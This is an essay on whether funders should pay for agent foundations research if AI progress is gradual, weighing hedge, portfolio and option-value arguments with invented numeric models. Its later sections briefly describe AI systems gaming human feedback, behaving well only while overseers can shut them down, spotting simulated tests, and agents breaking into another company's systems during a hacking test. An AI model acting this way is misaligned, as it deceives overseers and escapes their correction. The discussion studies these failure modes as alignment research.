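# Should funders pay for agent foundations research if AI progress is gradual? The hedge, portfolio and option-value arguments

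## Agent foundations, gradual takeoff and the funding question

Agent foundations is theoretical research on agency, goals, reasoning and decision-making, intended to help align advanced AI. Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend, including in situations that nobody tested. A lot of alignment research starts from existing systems. Researchers train a model, look for bad behaviour and change the training. Researchers in agent foundations instead ask what it would mean for an agent, however engineers build it, to reason soundly and act well on its goals, and they look for mathematics that answers the question.

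Much of the agenda comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's technical programme when smarter-than-human AI still looked decades away. The largest part of the programme was what MIRI called highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the branch of agent foundations that seeks complete, principled descriptions of how an AI should reason and decide.

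Soares and Fallenstein wanted such descriptions because they did not trust testing. In a 2002 experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator, and it turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. A system smarter than its designers could find stranger shortcuts with worse results, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted engineers to know exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why that particular system should be expected to solve it. Nobody can explain why a system works until it is built, but theorists could start stating the problem immediately.

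They used chess as their model. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search that whole tree, but anyone who understands the idealised player knows what a practical chess program approximates and can judge its shortcuts.

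### What the theorists work on

Textbook models place an agent outside the world it reasons about. The agent receives observations and takes actions, but nothing in the world can alter its internal workings. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, for example, a predictor receives one bit at a time, considers every computable process that could be producing the bits, gives simpler processes more weight, and predicts the next bit. None of those processes includes the predictor itself. A real AI runs on hardware inside the world it is predicting, so it should consider only worlds that contain it, and it cannot hold a fully detailed model of something larger than itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the resulting difficulties, including that such an agent must treat itself as another physical system, made of parts that may work against each other.

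Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed, so it favors defection. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same move as the agent, so the agent should cooperate, because joint cooperation is better for both than joint defection. Soares and Fallenstein, however, had no general answer for an opponent that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or that matches the agent only 98% of the time.

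A box can illustrate uncertainty about logical facts. A ball enters through a chute at the top, and a very complicated machine inside sends it out through one of two chutes at the bottom. Somebody who does not know which machine is in the box is uncertain in the ordinary way. Somebody who has the full blueprint may still not know where the ball will come out, because working it out takes too long. Standard probability theory does not allow for this second kind of uncertainty. If A logically implies B, then P(B | A) = 1, so a reasoner who knows the blueprint must already be certain of the exit. Yet programmers who have a program's full code still run it to find out what it does. Theorists have made some progress on the problem. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, cite logical induction, a formalism from 2016, as addressing several problems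 in epistemology and probability.

Another problem is how an AI can trust a successor smarter than itself. An AI that redesigns itself or builds its replacement cannot check the new system by working out everything it would do, because if it could, the new system would not be smarter. The AI has to reason more abstractly. An agent that relies on formal logic cannot conclude that its successor's reasoning is sound on the grounds that its own is sound and the successor reasons the same way. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot prove that a successor using the same system is consistent either. Practical AI systems do not reason by formal proof, so it is fair to suspect that the problem comes from the formal model and would not affect real systems. Soares and Fallenstein replied that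 many of the same obstacles carry over into early probabilistic logics.

### How theory might help

Many steps separate a theorem about consistency from a safer AI. Rice and Manheim distinguish four routes from one to the other. They found that people on both sides of the debate had different routes in mind, and often did not say which.

The least ambitious argument, incidental utility, is that the research helps people understand some topics that matter for safety, which is reason enough to do some of it. Wei Dai, for example, has argued that decision theory helps people understand the failures that a flawed decision procedure inside an AI could cause. Someone can accept this argument without thinking that theory is better than any other kind of safety research, so, as Rice and Manheim note, it is little help in dividing up a budget.

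Deconfusion is MIRI's word for replacing muddled concepts with ones that people can reason with, as mathematicians once did for infinity. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI compared aligning AI without such concepts to building a Moon rocket before anyone had invented calculus. Even without a finished theory, being much less confused might let engineers notice and explain safety problems they would otherwise miss.

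Under precise specification, the theory becomes exact enough that designers can build an agent from the ground up and know how it reasons internally. Abram Demski, then at MIRI, said he expected people to be able to do this at some point, though he did not necessarily claim it as his own project.

The goal of prediction is a theory that can forecast roughly how an arbitrary agent, including an opaque neural network, will behave. John Wentworth, who defends this goal, compares such a theory to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle calculate the behaviour of a gas from the laws that govern its particles, but in practice they can predict very little of interest without statistical mechanics.

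Rice and Manheim use quantifiers to distinguish specification from prediction. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict, to a satisfying degree, how advanced AI system x will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(x) true of at least one system (∃x P(x)), and prediction requires a theory that makes it true of all of them (∀x P(x)). This matters to funders because a theory that covers one purpose-built design helps only if somebody builds that design, while a theory of arbitrary agents would apply to whatever AI companies produce.

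The claim that theory helps can mean that it yields anything from clearer concepts to an exact specification, and a funder should assign very different odds to each. Theory will plausibly clarify concepts, but the value of this is hard to estimate. An exact theory would be very valuable, but several researchers doubt that one exists. Rohin Shah expects MIRI's theories to stay too imprecise to build on, and Paul Christiano has suspected that the details of good reasoning are simply messy. Daniel Dewey of the funder Open Philanthropy worried in 2017 that even a correct theory would be too cumbersome for practical systems.

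Rice and Manheim condense the case for HRAD into a logical formula with three conditions, all of which must hold: AI safety matters, safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the deconfusion, specification and prediction routes works. They leave incidental utility out of the formula because that argument supports a weaker conclusion. Gradual progress threatens only the condition about machine learning.

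### Gradual, but how fast?

"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a gradual takeoff, capability rises through many intermediate steps, so researchers can study weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. A discontinuity is a jump in capability large enough that lessons from earlier systems may not carry over. Iterative alignment means making AI safe by repeatedly building systems, observing their failures and fixing them.

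Takeoff counts as gradual if there are intermediate systems and people have time to learn from them. The definition doesn't specify a number of years, and a smooth curve can still climb very fast. The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds about half the time. On METR's original plot, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that rate held through a three-year research grant, the horizon would double nine times and end up about 500 times longer than at the start.

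The trend may not hold, but the rate looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although the horizons of individual models were much less robust. There are also signs of acceleration. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders cannot fully check that assessment because, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most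 informative.

Benchmarks may also overstate what AI can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they do so greatly for messy real research, and OpenAI's own numbers give him some support. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours at 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March. By contrast, METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but a funder who plans around the benchmark alone could misjudge AI's research ability by a good deal. Even so, the success rate of OpenAI's agents doubled in seven months, which is not slow progress.

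A large jump on a chart isn't always a discontinuity, either. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the longest measured time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 between two models released two and a half months apart, which proved wrong a forecast she had made in January. A four-month doubling time would have predicted a little under 8 hours. The confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement is compatible with both the smooth trend and a real jump. Even a large gain counts as a discontinuity only if what researchers learned from the older model stops being a good guide to the newer one, and time horizons don't measure that.

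### Why gradual progress seems to weaken the case for theory

If capability rises step by step, dangerous tendencies should show up first in systems too weak to do irreparable harm. Researchers can then study a real failure, try a fix, and see whether it works. Because the next system resembles the last, the fix has a decent chance of carrying over, and if it doesn't, the new failure should also be small enough to survive. In each round, researchers learn about the systems that companies are actually building, while theorists who started years earlier had to guess which problems those systems would have.

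Something like this loop is already running. During a test of their hacking abilities in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and that the growth sped up markedly after its response to the incident. This is evidence that a visible failure can redirect effort, but not yet that the effort produced a lasting fix.

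Gradual progress also weakens one of the original reasons for doing theory first. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could work on in 2014, and they said that most of the eventual alignment work could hardly begin without working designs for smarter-than-human systems. Theory was partly a way to make progress until there were systems to experiment on. Under a gradual takeoff, researchers can always experiment on systems closely related to the final one.

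The argument is vulnerable because it assumes that failures are visible when they occur, that people have time to fix them before the next system arrives, and that a fix for one generation still works on another. Defenders of theory dispute all three assumptions, mainly by describing failures that trial and error would miss. Whether people have enough time depends on the pace of progress. Ten intermediate systems in ten years give researchers far more time to learn than ten in eighteen months, though both sequences are gradual in the sense used here.

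### What would count as an answer

Should a funder who expects gradual progress still pay for agent foundations, and if so, how much?

How much support theory should get is a harder question than whether it should get any. Rice and Manheim report wide agreement that several approaches to AI safety are better than one, but people who agree on this can still disagree about nearly everything that affects a budget. In a field of a thousand researchers, one funder might want 1% working on theory, which is ten people, and another might want 20%, which is two hundred. Both would say theory deserves support. A useful answer is therefore a share of effort, counting people as well as money, with an explanation of what evidence would raise or lower it.

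A claim that a funder expects gradual progress should also give a probability. A funder who thinks gradual progress is 95% likely and one who thinks it is 60% likely both expect it, but the second has more reason to prepare for a jump. Theory's share of funding should be measured across the whole field, since any single grantmaker controls only part of it. A small foundation could give its entire budget to theory, and theory could still make up only a few per cent of all alignment research. Whether that is a sensible use of the foundation's budget depends on what other funders are already paying for.

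## Hedges, portfolios and options applied to research

Suppose a funder thinks it 80% likely that trial and error will be enough to make advanced AI safe. Three arguments might still persuade that funder to pay for some theoretical research. People often treat them as one, although they rest on different premises and justify different budgets.

A hedge is a bet that pays off when the main bet fails. A wheat farmer who buys drought insurance expects to lose a little money on it over the years, but it pays out in the year the crop dies. The argument for funding theory as a hedge is that theory would help in the cases where iterative alignment isn't enough. Theory can be a good hedge even if it is the worse bet overall, but it has to work when trial and error doesn't, not only when alignment turns out to be easy.

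The portfolio argument is that a field should spread its effort over several approaches rather than put it all into the one that looks best. This doesn't favour theory in particular. A field could follow the argument by pursuing ten kinds of experimental work, and all ten could fail for the same reason.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until the chooser knows more, and here the choice is whether to expand theory research later. A funder who accepts this argument pays mainly for a small group that could grow quickly, and early results are a bonus. If a dangerous jump in capability came without warning, finished theory might help, so research funded as a hedge could be useful, but the option would be worthless because nobody would have time to expand the research.

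### Why the comparison with finance breaks down

Some AI safety researchers defend diversification by comparing research to investing. If a field puts everything into the approach with the highest expected value and that approach fails, the whole field fails. On this view, an individual can sensibly specialise in whatever looks best, but if everyone does that and their judgements agree, the field crowds into one or two areas. Defenders cite early safety researchers who put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, because it looked like the most likely route to general AI. Few of them worked on deep learning, which turned out to be at least as promising.

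Other researchers reply that the comparison is mistaken, and they are right on the central point. Losing half your savings hurts more than gaining the same amount helps, so an investor will accept a lower average return in exchange for a narrower spread of outcomes. A funder trying to prevent a catastrophe has no reason to make that trade, because the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and the funder can only try to lower its probability.

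Suppose approach A would prevent a catastrophe with probability 10% if it got all the effort, and approach B with probability 6%. Suppose also that returns are proportional to effort, and that the cases where A works don't overlap with those where B works. An even split then gives 5% from A and 3% from B, or 8% in total, so it is more likely to fail than putting everything into A. But the split has lower variance. An event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.0736 for the split and 0.09 for A alone. A funder who preferred low variance, as investors usually do, would therefore choose the worse allocation.

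Diversifying can still be right, but it needs another justification, such as diminishing returns. If the first researchers in an area take its best problems, the hundredth empirical researcher may add less than the first theorist, even if empirical work is much better on average. But returns may rise before they fall. Research is hard to do alone, and a second or third colleague can make everyone more productive. It is also possible that alignment research reduces risk only once some approach is fully mature. In that case, returns could keep rising for a long time, and the field should concentrate on one approach.

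Comparative advantage would also justify funding some theory. Suppose a unit of theory is worth a quarter as much as a unit of empirical work, and a logician can produce either six units of theory or one unit of empirical work a year. The logician's theory is then worth 1.5 units of empirical work, so the logician should do theory. This justifies paying for that logician, but not persuading a gifted experimenter to switch.

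The remaining justification is value of information, the expected gain from learning something before a decision has to be made. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, gives the standard definition. Someone chooses an action x, and the payoff U(x, z) also depends on an unknown fact z. The value of learning z first is

VOI = E[max over x of U(x, z)] − max over x of E[U(x, z)].

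The left-hand term is the chooser's expected payoff from learning the fact and then picking the best action. The right-hand term is the best expected payoff from picking without learning it. The difference is never negative if the information is free.

Suppose a funder has one large grant to give. Suppose also that empirical work is worth 10 if trial and error suffices and nothing otherwise, while theory is worth 8 if trial and error fails and nothing otherwise. If the funder is 80% confident that trial and error suffices, the expected value is 8 for empirical work and 1.6 for theory, so the funder picks empirical work. If the funder could first find out whether trial and error suffices, the expected value would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, so the information is worth 1.6.

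Information has no value for a funding decision if no possible answer would change that decision. Small exploratory grants for theory are therefore useful for learning whether theory is tractable only if the funder could tell a promising result from an unpromising one and would change the budget in response.

### Parallel research paths

Economists worked out a sounder version of the eggs-and-baskets argument for military aircraft. Nelson (1959) worked at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that studied research policy for the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, he asked how many competing projects the Air Force should run at once. He concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, is very unsure which alternative is best, and can build prototypes that are cheap compared with the whole system.

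He published a fuller model in 1961, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through its numbers. In the model, the Air Force wants a new fighter and has several untried designs. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40% chance of proving good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and develop a good one if it finds one.

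The Air Force could also build prototypes one at a time, an option that Nelson left out and Scherer added. It would start a second or third prototype only if tests of the previous one went badly, and it would develop the third whatever the tests showed. The last column of the table includes a charge of $1 million for each month of waiting, as Nelson did in one version.

| Strategy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
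|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two in parallel | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three in parallel | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Up to three in series | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

In Nelson's analysis, developing two prototypes is cheaper and faster than developing one, even though the Air Force will discard one of them. He compared expected costs, so the result doesn't depend on risk aversion. The extra prototype saves more than it costs because the Air Force chooses after seeing the tests, a gain known as the value of information. Unlike the comparison with a share portfolio, this reasoning applies to a funder who cares only about the probability of catastrophe.

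In AI safety, the series strategy would mean relying on trial and error and paying for theory only if trial and error visibly fails. In the fighter example, this strategy saves $7.6 million compared with building two prototypes in parallel but takes about 15 months longer, so it is the better choice only if a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars. The faster AI advances, the more is lost with each month of delay, and the weaker the case for waiting to fund theory.

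Strategies that mix parallel and series work often do best. Scherer calculated how many experiments a firm should plan when each has only a 1% chance of success and a success brings in a steady stream of profit. For one size of profit stream, a firm that had to run every experiment in the first year should run 108, for a 66% chance of at least one success. A firm that could spread them over two years and stop early should plan up to 174, for an 83% chance, and would expect to finish in 1.42 years. Spreading the work over two years raised profits substantially, but extending it to three or four added little more. Scherer also found that when approaches differ in their chances of success, a firm using a mixed strategy should try the likeliest ones first. If trial and error is the likeliest to succeed, this favours starting with a field made up mostly of empirical researchers.

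The wartime atomic bomb project is the most famous case of parallel research. In 1942 the US government was backing five ways of producing the bomb's material, at an estimated $100 million each, and it carried four of them into production. The ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two favourites, but less than a year later the government cancelled the plant because the method had proved intractable. A programme that had funded only the centrifuge would have been left without a workable method. But people remember this case because it worked, and Scherer notes that nobody has systematic evidence on how widely organisations use parallel paths.

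Agent foundations meets some of Nelson's conditions. Researchers in the field want a large advance, experts disagree about how to get it, and a theory group is cheap compared with an AI company's training runs. But the Air Force can test-fly fighter prototypes and know after 20 months which design is good, while a funder may watch a theory group for ten years and still not know whether its approach is good. Without a similar test, funding several approaches in parallel is much less useful for the same cost.

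The value of running projects in parallel also depends on how correlated they are. Scherer compared choosing projects to throwing darts at a board of 100 prizes, where hitting the same prize twice adds nothing. His darts landed independently. If a single organisation favours certain broad approaches, more darts land in the same place and the average payoff falls. Several teams refining similar training methods have this problem. A theory group probably doesn't, because it works from different assumptions, and this is the best argument for funding one that the economics of parallel research provides.

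### Working out a share

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a funder's beliefs might turn into a budget. It assumes a 0.8 probability that trial and error suffices, in which case only empirical work matters, and a 0.2 probability that it doesn't, in which case only theory matters. Theory is a quarter as productive in the case where it matters as empirical work is in the other case. Returns to each are logarithmic, so going from 10 researchers to 20 is worth as much as going from 100 to 200.

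If s is the share of the field's effort that goes to theory, the expected value of the allocation is

V(s) = 0.8 ln(1 − s) + 0.2 × 0.25 × ln(s).

At the best share of researchers in theory, s, moving one more person from empirical work to theory gains as much as it loses. This gives 0.05/s = 0.8/(1 − s), so s = 0.05/0.85, or about 6%, which is 59 people in a field of a thousand. If AI developers would use the results only half the time, the 0.05 becomes 0.025 and the share falls to 0.025/0.825, or about 3%.

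The share is sensitive to the funder's confidence in trial and error.

| Probability that trial and error suffices | Theory's share if developers always use the results | Theory's share if they use them half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 60% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

The left-hand column gives the probability that trial and error will be enough. This will usually be lower than the probability of gradual progress, because trial and error could fail even if capability rises smoothly, for instance if failures stay hidden. A funder who is 95% sure of a gradual takeoff might be only 80% sure that trial and error will be enough.

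The assumption that theory is a quarter as productive needs the same care, because it has to hold in the worlds where trial and error has failed. Those may be the worlds where alignment is hardest, and theorists might struggle there as well. If theory were only a tenth as productive there, its share would drop from 6% to 2.4%. However, the model might also undervalue theory, because it leaves out any benefit from theory when trial and error succeeds. Clearer concepts might help empirical researchers then too.

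A more basic weakness is that logarithmic returns guarantee theory some money by assumption. Because ln(s) falls without limit as s approaches zero, theory's share would stay above zero even if theory were a million times less productive than empirical work. The same allocation also maximises the product E^0.8 × T^0.05, where E is empirical effort and T is theoretical effort. That product is zero when T is zero, which implies that there is no safety at all without theory. Few people who have 80% confidence in trial and error would accept that. The model can help someone who already wants to fund theory decide how much to spend, but it can't show that theory should get any money.

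A small change to the curve can change the best allocation a lot. If the value of n researchers is instead ln(1 + n/50), the first few dozen each add roughly the same amount and diminishing returns set in gradually. With the other assumptions unchanged and a thousand researchers in all, the best allocation to theory falls from 59 people to about 15. If developers would use the results only half the time, the best allocation falls from 30 people to zero.

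The best share for theory can also be zero if a working group has a minimum size. In a field of 100 researchers, 3% is three people. Suppose a theory group needs ten to make progress, so the choice is between ten and none. Moving ten people out of empirical work lowers expected value by 0.8 × ln(100/90), or about 0.084. If developers use the results half the time, theory is both necessary and used with probability 0.1, so the group would have to be worth at least 0.84 in those cases. That equals the benefit of multiplying empirical effort by 2.3 in the worlds where empirical work is what matters. A funder who doubts that ten theorists could contribute that much should fund none.

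### Choices that are hard to undo

Neither Nelson's model nor the share calculation covers irreversible decisions. In 1974, the economists Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and separately Claude Henry, studied whether to develop land whose value as wilderness was uncertain. Because development is permanent but can be postponed, waiting has a benefit that an ordinary comparison of expected values misses if people will learn more about the wilderness's value in the meantime.

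Graham-Tomasi sets this out as a choice over two periods. In an example with invented numbers, developing the land yields 10 in each period. Leaving it alone yields 8 in the first period and, in the second, either 4 with probability 0.7 or 20 with probability 0.3, for an expected yield of 8.8. Development has the higher expected yield in both periods, so a planner who ignores the chance to learn develops at once and expects 20 in total. A planner who waits, learns what the undeveloped land will yield and then chooses the better use expects 8 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 21.

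In the same example, option value differs from the value of information. The value of information is 1, the difference between the best plan with learning (21) and the best plan without it (20). Option value is the amount the planner should add to the value of leaving the land alone to account for being able to learn before deciding. Leaving it alone now and deciding later without new information would yield 18, so learning first adds 3. Learning adds nothing if the planner has already built, so the option value is 3. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, define option value in general as the difference between the value of information after one choice and its value after the other.

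Fisher and Hanemann point out that flexibility carries a premium whether or not the decision-maker dislikes risk. The objection to the share-portfolio comparison therefore does not apply to the option argument. A funder who cares only about the probability of catastrophe still has reason to keep useful choices open.

They also looked at cases where doing nothing is the irreversible choice. If a city keeps polluting a lake, the trout may never come back, even after the water is clean. If it builds a treatment plant and later learns that the lake was in no danger, it can resume the pollution. Defenders of theory can make a similar argument for funding a research group. A funder who keeps a group going can close it next year, but once its members have taken other jobs, new money may not bring them back. The strength of this argument depends on how hard the group would be to rebuild.

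But the theory of options gives equally good reasons to hold back. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that most business investments are largely irreversible and that firms can usually postpone them while they wait for information. Dixit and Pindyck (1995), in *The New Option View of Investment*, presented this approach, now known as real options, as a correction to the orthodox theory of investment. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), McDonald and Siegel found in simulations that, under quite ordinary assumptions, a firm may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs. A year of a good researcher's time is about as irreversible as an investment can be, so a funder could cite the same literature to justify keeping theorists on other work until the need for agent foundations research is clearer.

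These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to spending on different scales. Dixit and Pindyck's *The Options Approach to Capital Investment* describes research and development as spending that creates opportunities for a company to make much larger investments later, in plants and marketing. In agent foundations, a small core group corresponds to the early research, and a programme of several hundred people corresponds to the plant. Options reasoning can support paying for the core group now and delaying the larger programme.

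The source of the information also matters. Fisher and Hanemann assume that it arrives whatever the decision-maker does, through the passage of time or from separate research. Evidence about whether trial and error is working fits that assumption. It will come mostly from AI companies and empirical researchers, so a funder doesn't need to pay theorists to get it. But somebody has to do agent foundations research to find out whether it can deliver anything.

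### What a core group would be worth

The option to expand theory has a price that a funder can estimate, at least roughly. Take another set of invented numbers. There is a 10% chance of a timely warning, meaning clear evidence that trial and error won't be enough, early enough for new research to matter. Funders then expand theory research. If a core group already exists, the expanded programme prevents the catastrophe with probability 20%, and if it has to start from nothing it does so with probability 5%. The core group is therefore worth

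0.10 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points off the probability of catastrophe.

The group adds 1.5 percentage points rather than the whole 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 points, because a late start would provide half a point without it. The gap between 20% and 5% therefore matters more than either figure. A core group might supply well-posed problems, experienced supervisors and knowledge of what has already failed. If newcomers could pick all that up from published papers in a few months, the gap might be 3 points instead of 15, and the group would add only 0.3 points. The estimate also assumes that funders would act on the warning. If they did so only half the time, the group would add 0.75 points instead of 1.5.

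The funder should compare the option's value with the group's opportunity cost, which is what its members would add elsewhere. If the option is worth 1.5 points, the funder should keep the group together if its members would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 point in empirical research, and encourage them to move if they would lower it by 2 points. If the group has fifteen members, the option is worth 0.1 points per person. That is very high, since a thousand safety researchers who each contributed as much would reduce the risk by 100 percentage points. If a field of a thousand instead lowers the risk by 10 points, the average researcher contributes 0.01 points, and fifteen contribute 0.15. The core group would match those 0.15 points if it raised the expanded programme's chance of success by 1.5 points.

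So the option can be good value even on much more pessimistic assumptions than the ones above, provided that the group stays small. The case is weaker if the people capable of agent foundations research are well above average at other safety work, which they may be. The 10% chance of a warning that is both clear and timely may also be too high, because clear warnings tend to come late.

A funder also can't simply add the option's value to the benefits behind the 6% share, because counting the same rescue as both a hedge and an option would make theory look better than it is. In the share model, trial and error fails 20% of the time. If a timely warning comes in half of those cases, the option covers that half. In the other half, only theory that researchers have already finished can help.

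The hedge and option arguments also favour different ways of running a group. A funder buying a hedge should want finished results that engineers could apply at short notice, and more researchers will usually produce more of them. A funder buying an option should care more that the group trains newcomers and writes down its open problems clearly, and extra members add little beyond a certain size. The option buyer can also fund the group one year at a time. If the 10% chance of a warning is spread evenly over five years, each year of keeping the group adds 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.3 percentage points, which the funder can compare with the alternatives at every renewal.

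## The case that theory matters where trial and error fails

Theory is a useful hedge only if a good part of the danger lies in cases where trial and error breaks down. John Wentworth, the theorist who hopes for a statistical mechanics of agents, thinks that most of it does. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, starts from the observation that trial and error works well in most technical fields. His argument about AI then runs as follows:

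1. Where people can see alignment problems and iterate on them, they can probably fix them, and humanity probably survives.
2. So most of the risk lies in worlds where iteration fails.
3. So people who want to reduce the risk should mostly work on those worlds.

A "world" here is one of the ways the future might go. The list does not mention agent foundations, so Wentworth's conclusion supports a grant for theory only if theoretical research makes progress on alignment in the worlds where iteration fails.

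Two well-known ways for iteration to fail are a sudden jump in capability and a system that behaves well to deceive its overseers. Wentworth considers both dangerous, but he doesn't count either among the most robust failures, so most of his case holds even if capability rises smoothly.

### How iteration can fail under gradual progress

Wentworth gives the example of a software executive who, worried about bugs, pays developers a bonus for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The easiest way to earn the bonus is to stop the software from reporting errors. Customers still run into the same bugs, and over time probably more of them, because nobody at the company can see the bugs.

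He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training AI models, has the same flaw. People rate what a model does, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This fixes some problems, but it also rewards any mistake that the raters regularly overlook. The model doesn't have to be clever or deceptive, so this can start in weak systems.

Developers can partly protect themselves. When statisticians run many comparisons, a few will look impressive by chance, so they demand stronger evidence from each one. An AI developer could likewise give extra scrutiny to a model it has retrained many times. It could also hold back a set of tests it never trains against, and stop if the model fails any of them. But held-back tests catch only the kinds of problem that somebody thought to test for.

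Wentworth uses leaded petrol as a historical example of not knowing what to look for. It made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory trial would have had to be large and last decades to show the harm to people. The example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because doctors already knew that lead was poisonous and some warned against the fuel in the 1920s. That arguably makes it a stronger example of the value of theory, since people who understood lead didn't need to wait for the results. Asking a capable AI what to look for is only a partial substitute for theory, because people have to be able to check the answer.

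Some goals are also hard to measure. In an example Wentworth borrows from Paul Christiano, a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. But someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice has no quick way to measure whether he has reached the right answer. Similarly, police can reduce reported crime without preventing any. Christiano expected people to patch such measures for a while, until the patching became too complicated for human reasoning. He thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

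Other failures may appear only once nobody can correct the system. An AI that would resist its overseers if it could has an incentive to behave well while they can still shut it down. Testers can simulate a loss of control, but a capable system may recognise the simulation. Even if progress is gradual, there could be one step after which people can no longer intervene.

Developers may have to succeed at the first critical attempt, but they may still learn a lot from experiments beforehand, for instance by planting faults in small models and checking whether their methods find them. If people hand over control to many systems over many years, there may be no single critical attempt. The remaining difficulty is partly institutional, because a company can build its next model without solving alignment, whereas an aircraft maker can't go any further until its aircraft flies.

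### Does effort belong where the risk is?

Wentworth's first premise is plausible, but it takes for granted that people act on the problems they see. A company in a race might see a problem and release the system anyway. How often that happens affects the second premise too. Let q be the probability that iteration works, meaning that people can see failures and could correct them in time. Let d₁ be the chance of catastrophe if iteration works and d₂ the chance if it fails. The total risk is

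R = q d₁ + (1 − q) d₂.

Suppose the chance that iteration works (q) is 80%, and the risk is 2% if it works (d₁) and 50% if it fails (d₂). The total risk is then 1.6 + 10 = 11.6 percentage points, and 86% of it comes from cases where iteration fails, much as Wentworth says. If careless companies push d₁ up to 10%, the total is 8 + 10 = 18 points, and only 56% comes from those cases. Better management or regulation would then address almost as much of the risk as solving the hard technical problem would.

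The inference from where the risk lies to where effort should go is weaker. A world that contains most of the risk deserves most of the effort only if effort does some good there. Some researchers also reply to Wentworth that people's choices today affect which world they end up in. Interpretability research, which examines a model's internals to learn how it produces its outputs, could make hidden problems visible. Secure test environments could let developers study dangerous systems while keeping them contained. Both would raise q.

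With the first set of numbers, raising q by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.01 × (0.50 − 0.02), or 0.48 points. Lowering d₂ by one point lowers the total by only 0.2 points. A theory grant would therefore have to cut d₂ by 2.4 points to match an equally expensive grant that raised q by one. Keeping iteration working reduces risk more when d₂ is higher, so if d₂ were 90%, the theory grant would have to cut it by 4.4 points.

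Doubts about iteration have the opposite effect. If q were 20% and d₂ 50%, theory would need to cut d₂ by only 0.6 points to match a one-point rise in q. Defenders of theory can also say that q depends on how alignment works, which nobody can change. But q is completely fixed only if every proposal for making iteration safer is useless, which is a lot to assume. The gains from those proposals could still be small.

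The premise that theory can work where trial and error fails is the hardest to defend. Scientists have hardly ever solved a major problem without experiments on the thing they were studying. Physicists reason about whether black holes destroy information, which they can't test directly, but they use theories tested thoroughly elsewhere. Agent foundations has no comparable theory of agency to extend. If a jump in capability made lessons from earlier systems useless, a theory based on those systems might fail for the same reason.

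Researchers can also sometimes make a seemingly untestable question testable, at least on toy examples. For this reason, people sympathetic to Wentworth's argument consider interpretability a main approach. His three steps therefore support interpretability at least as well as they support agent foundations. The case for theory is stronger where researchers lack a definition, because tools for reading a model's internals are of limited use to someone who can't say what deception or a goal would look like there.

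### Can anyone know that iteration will fail?

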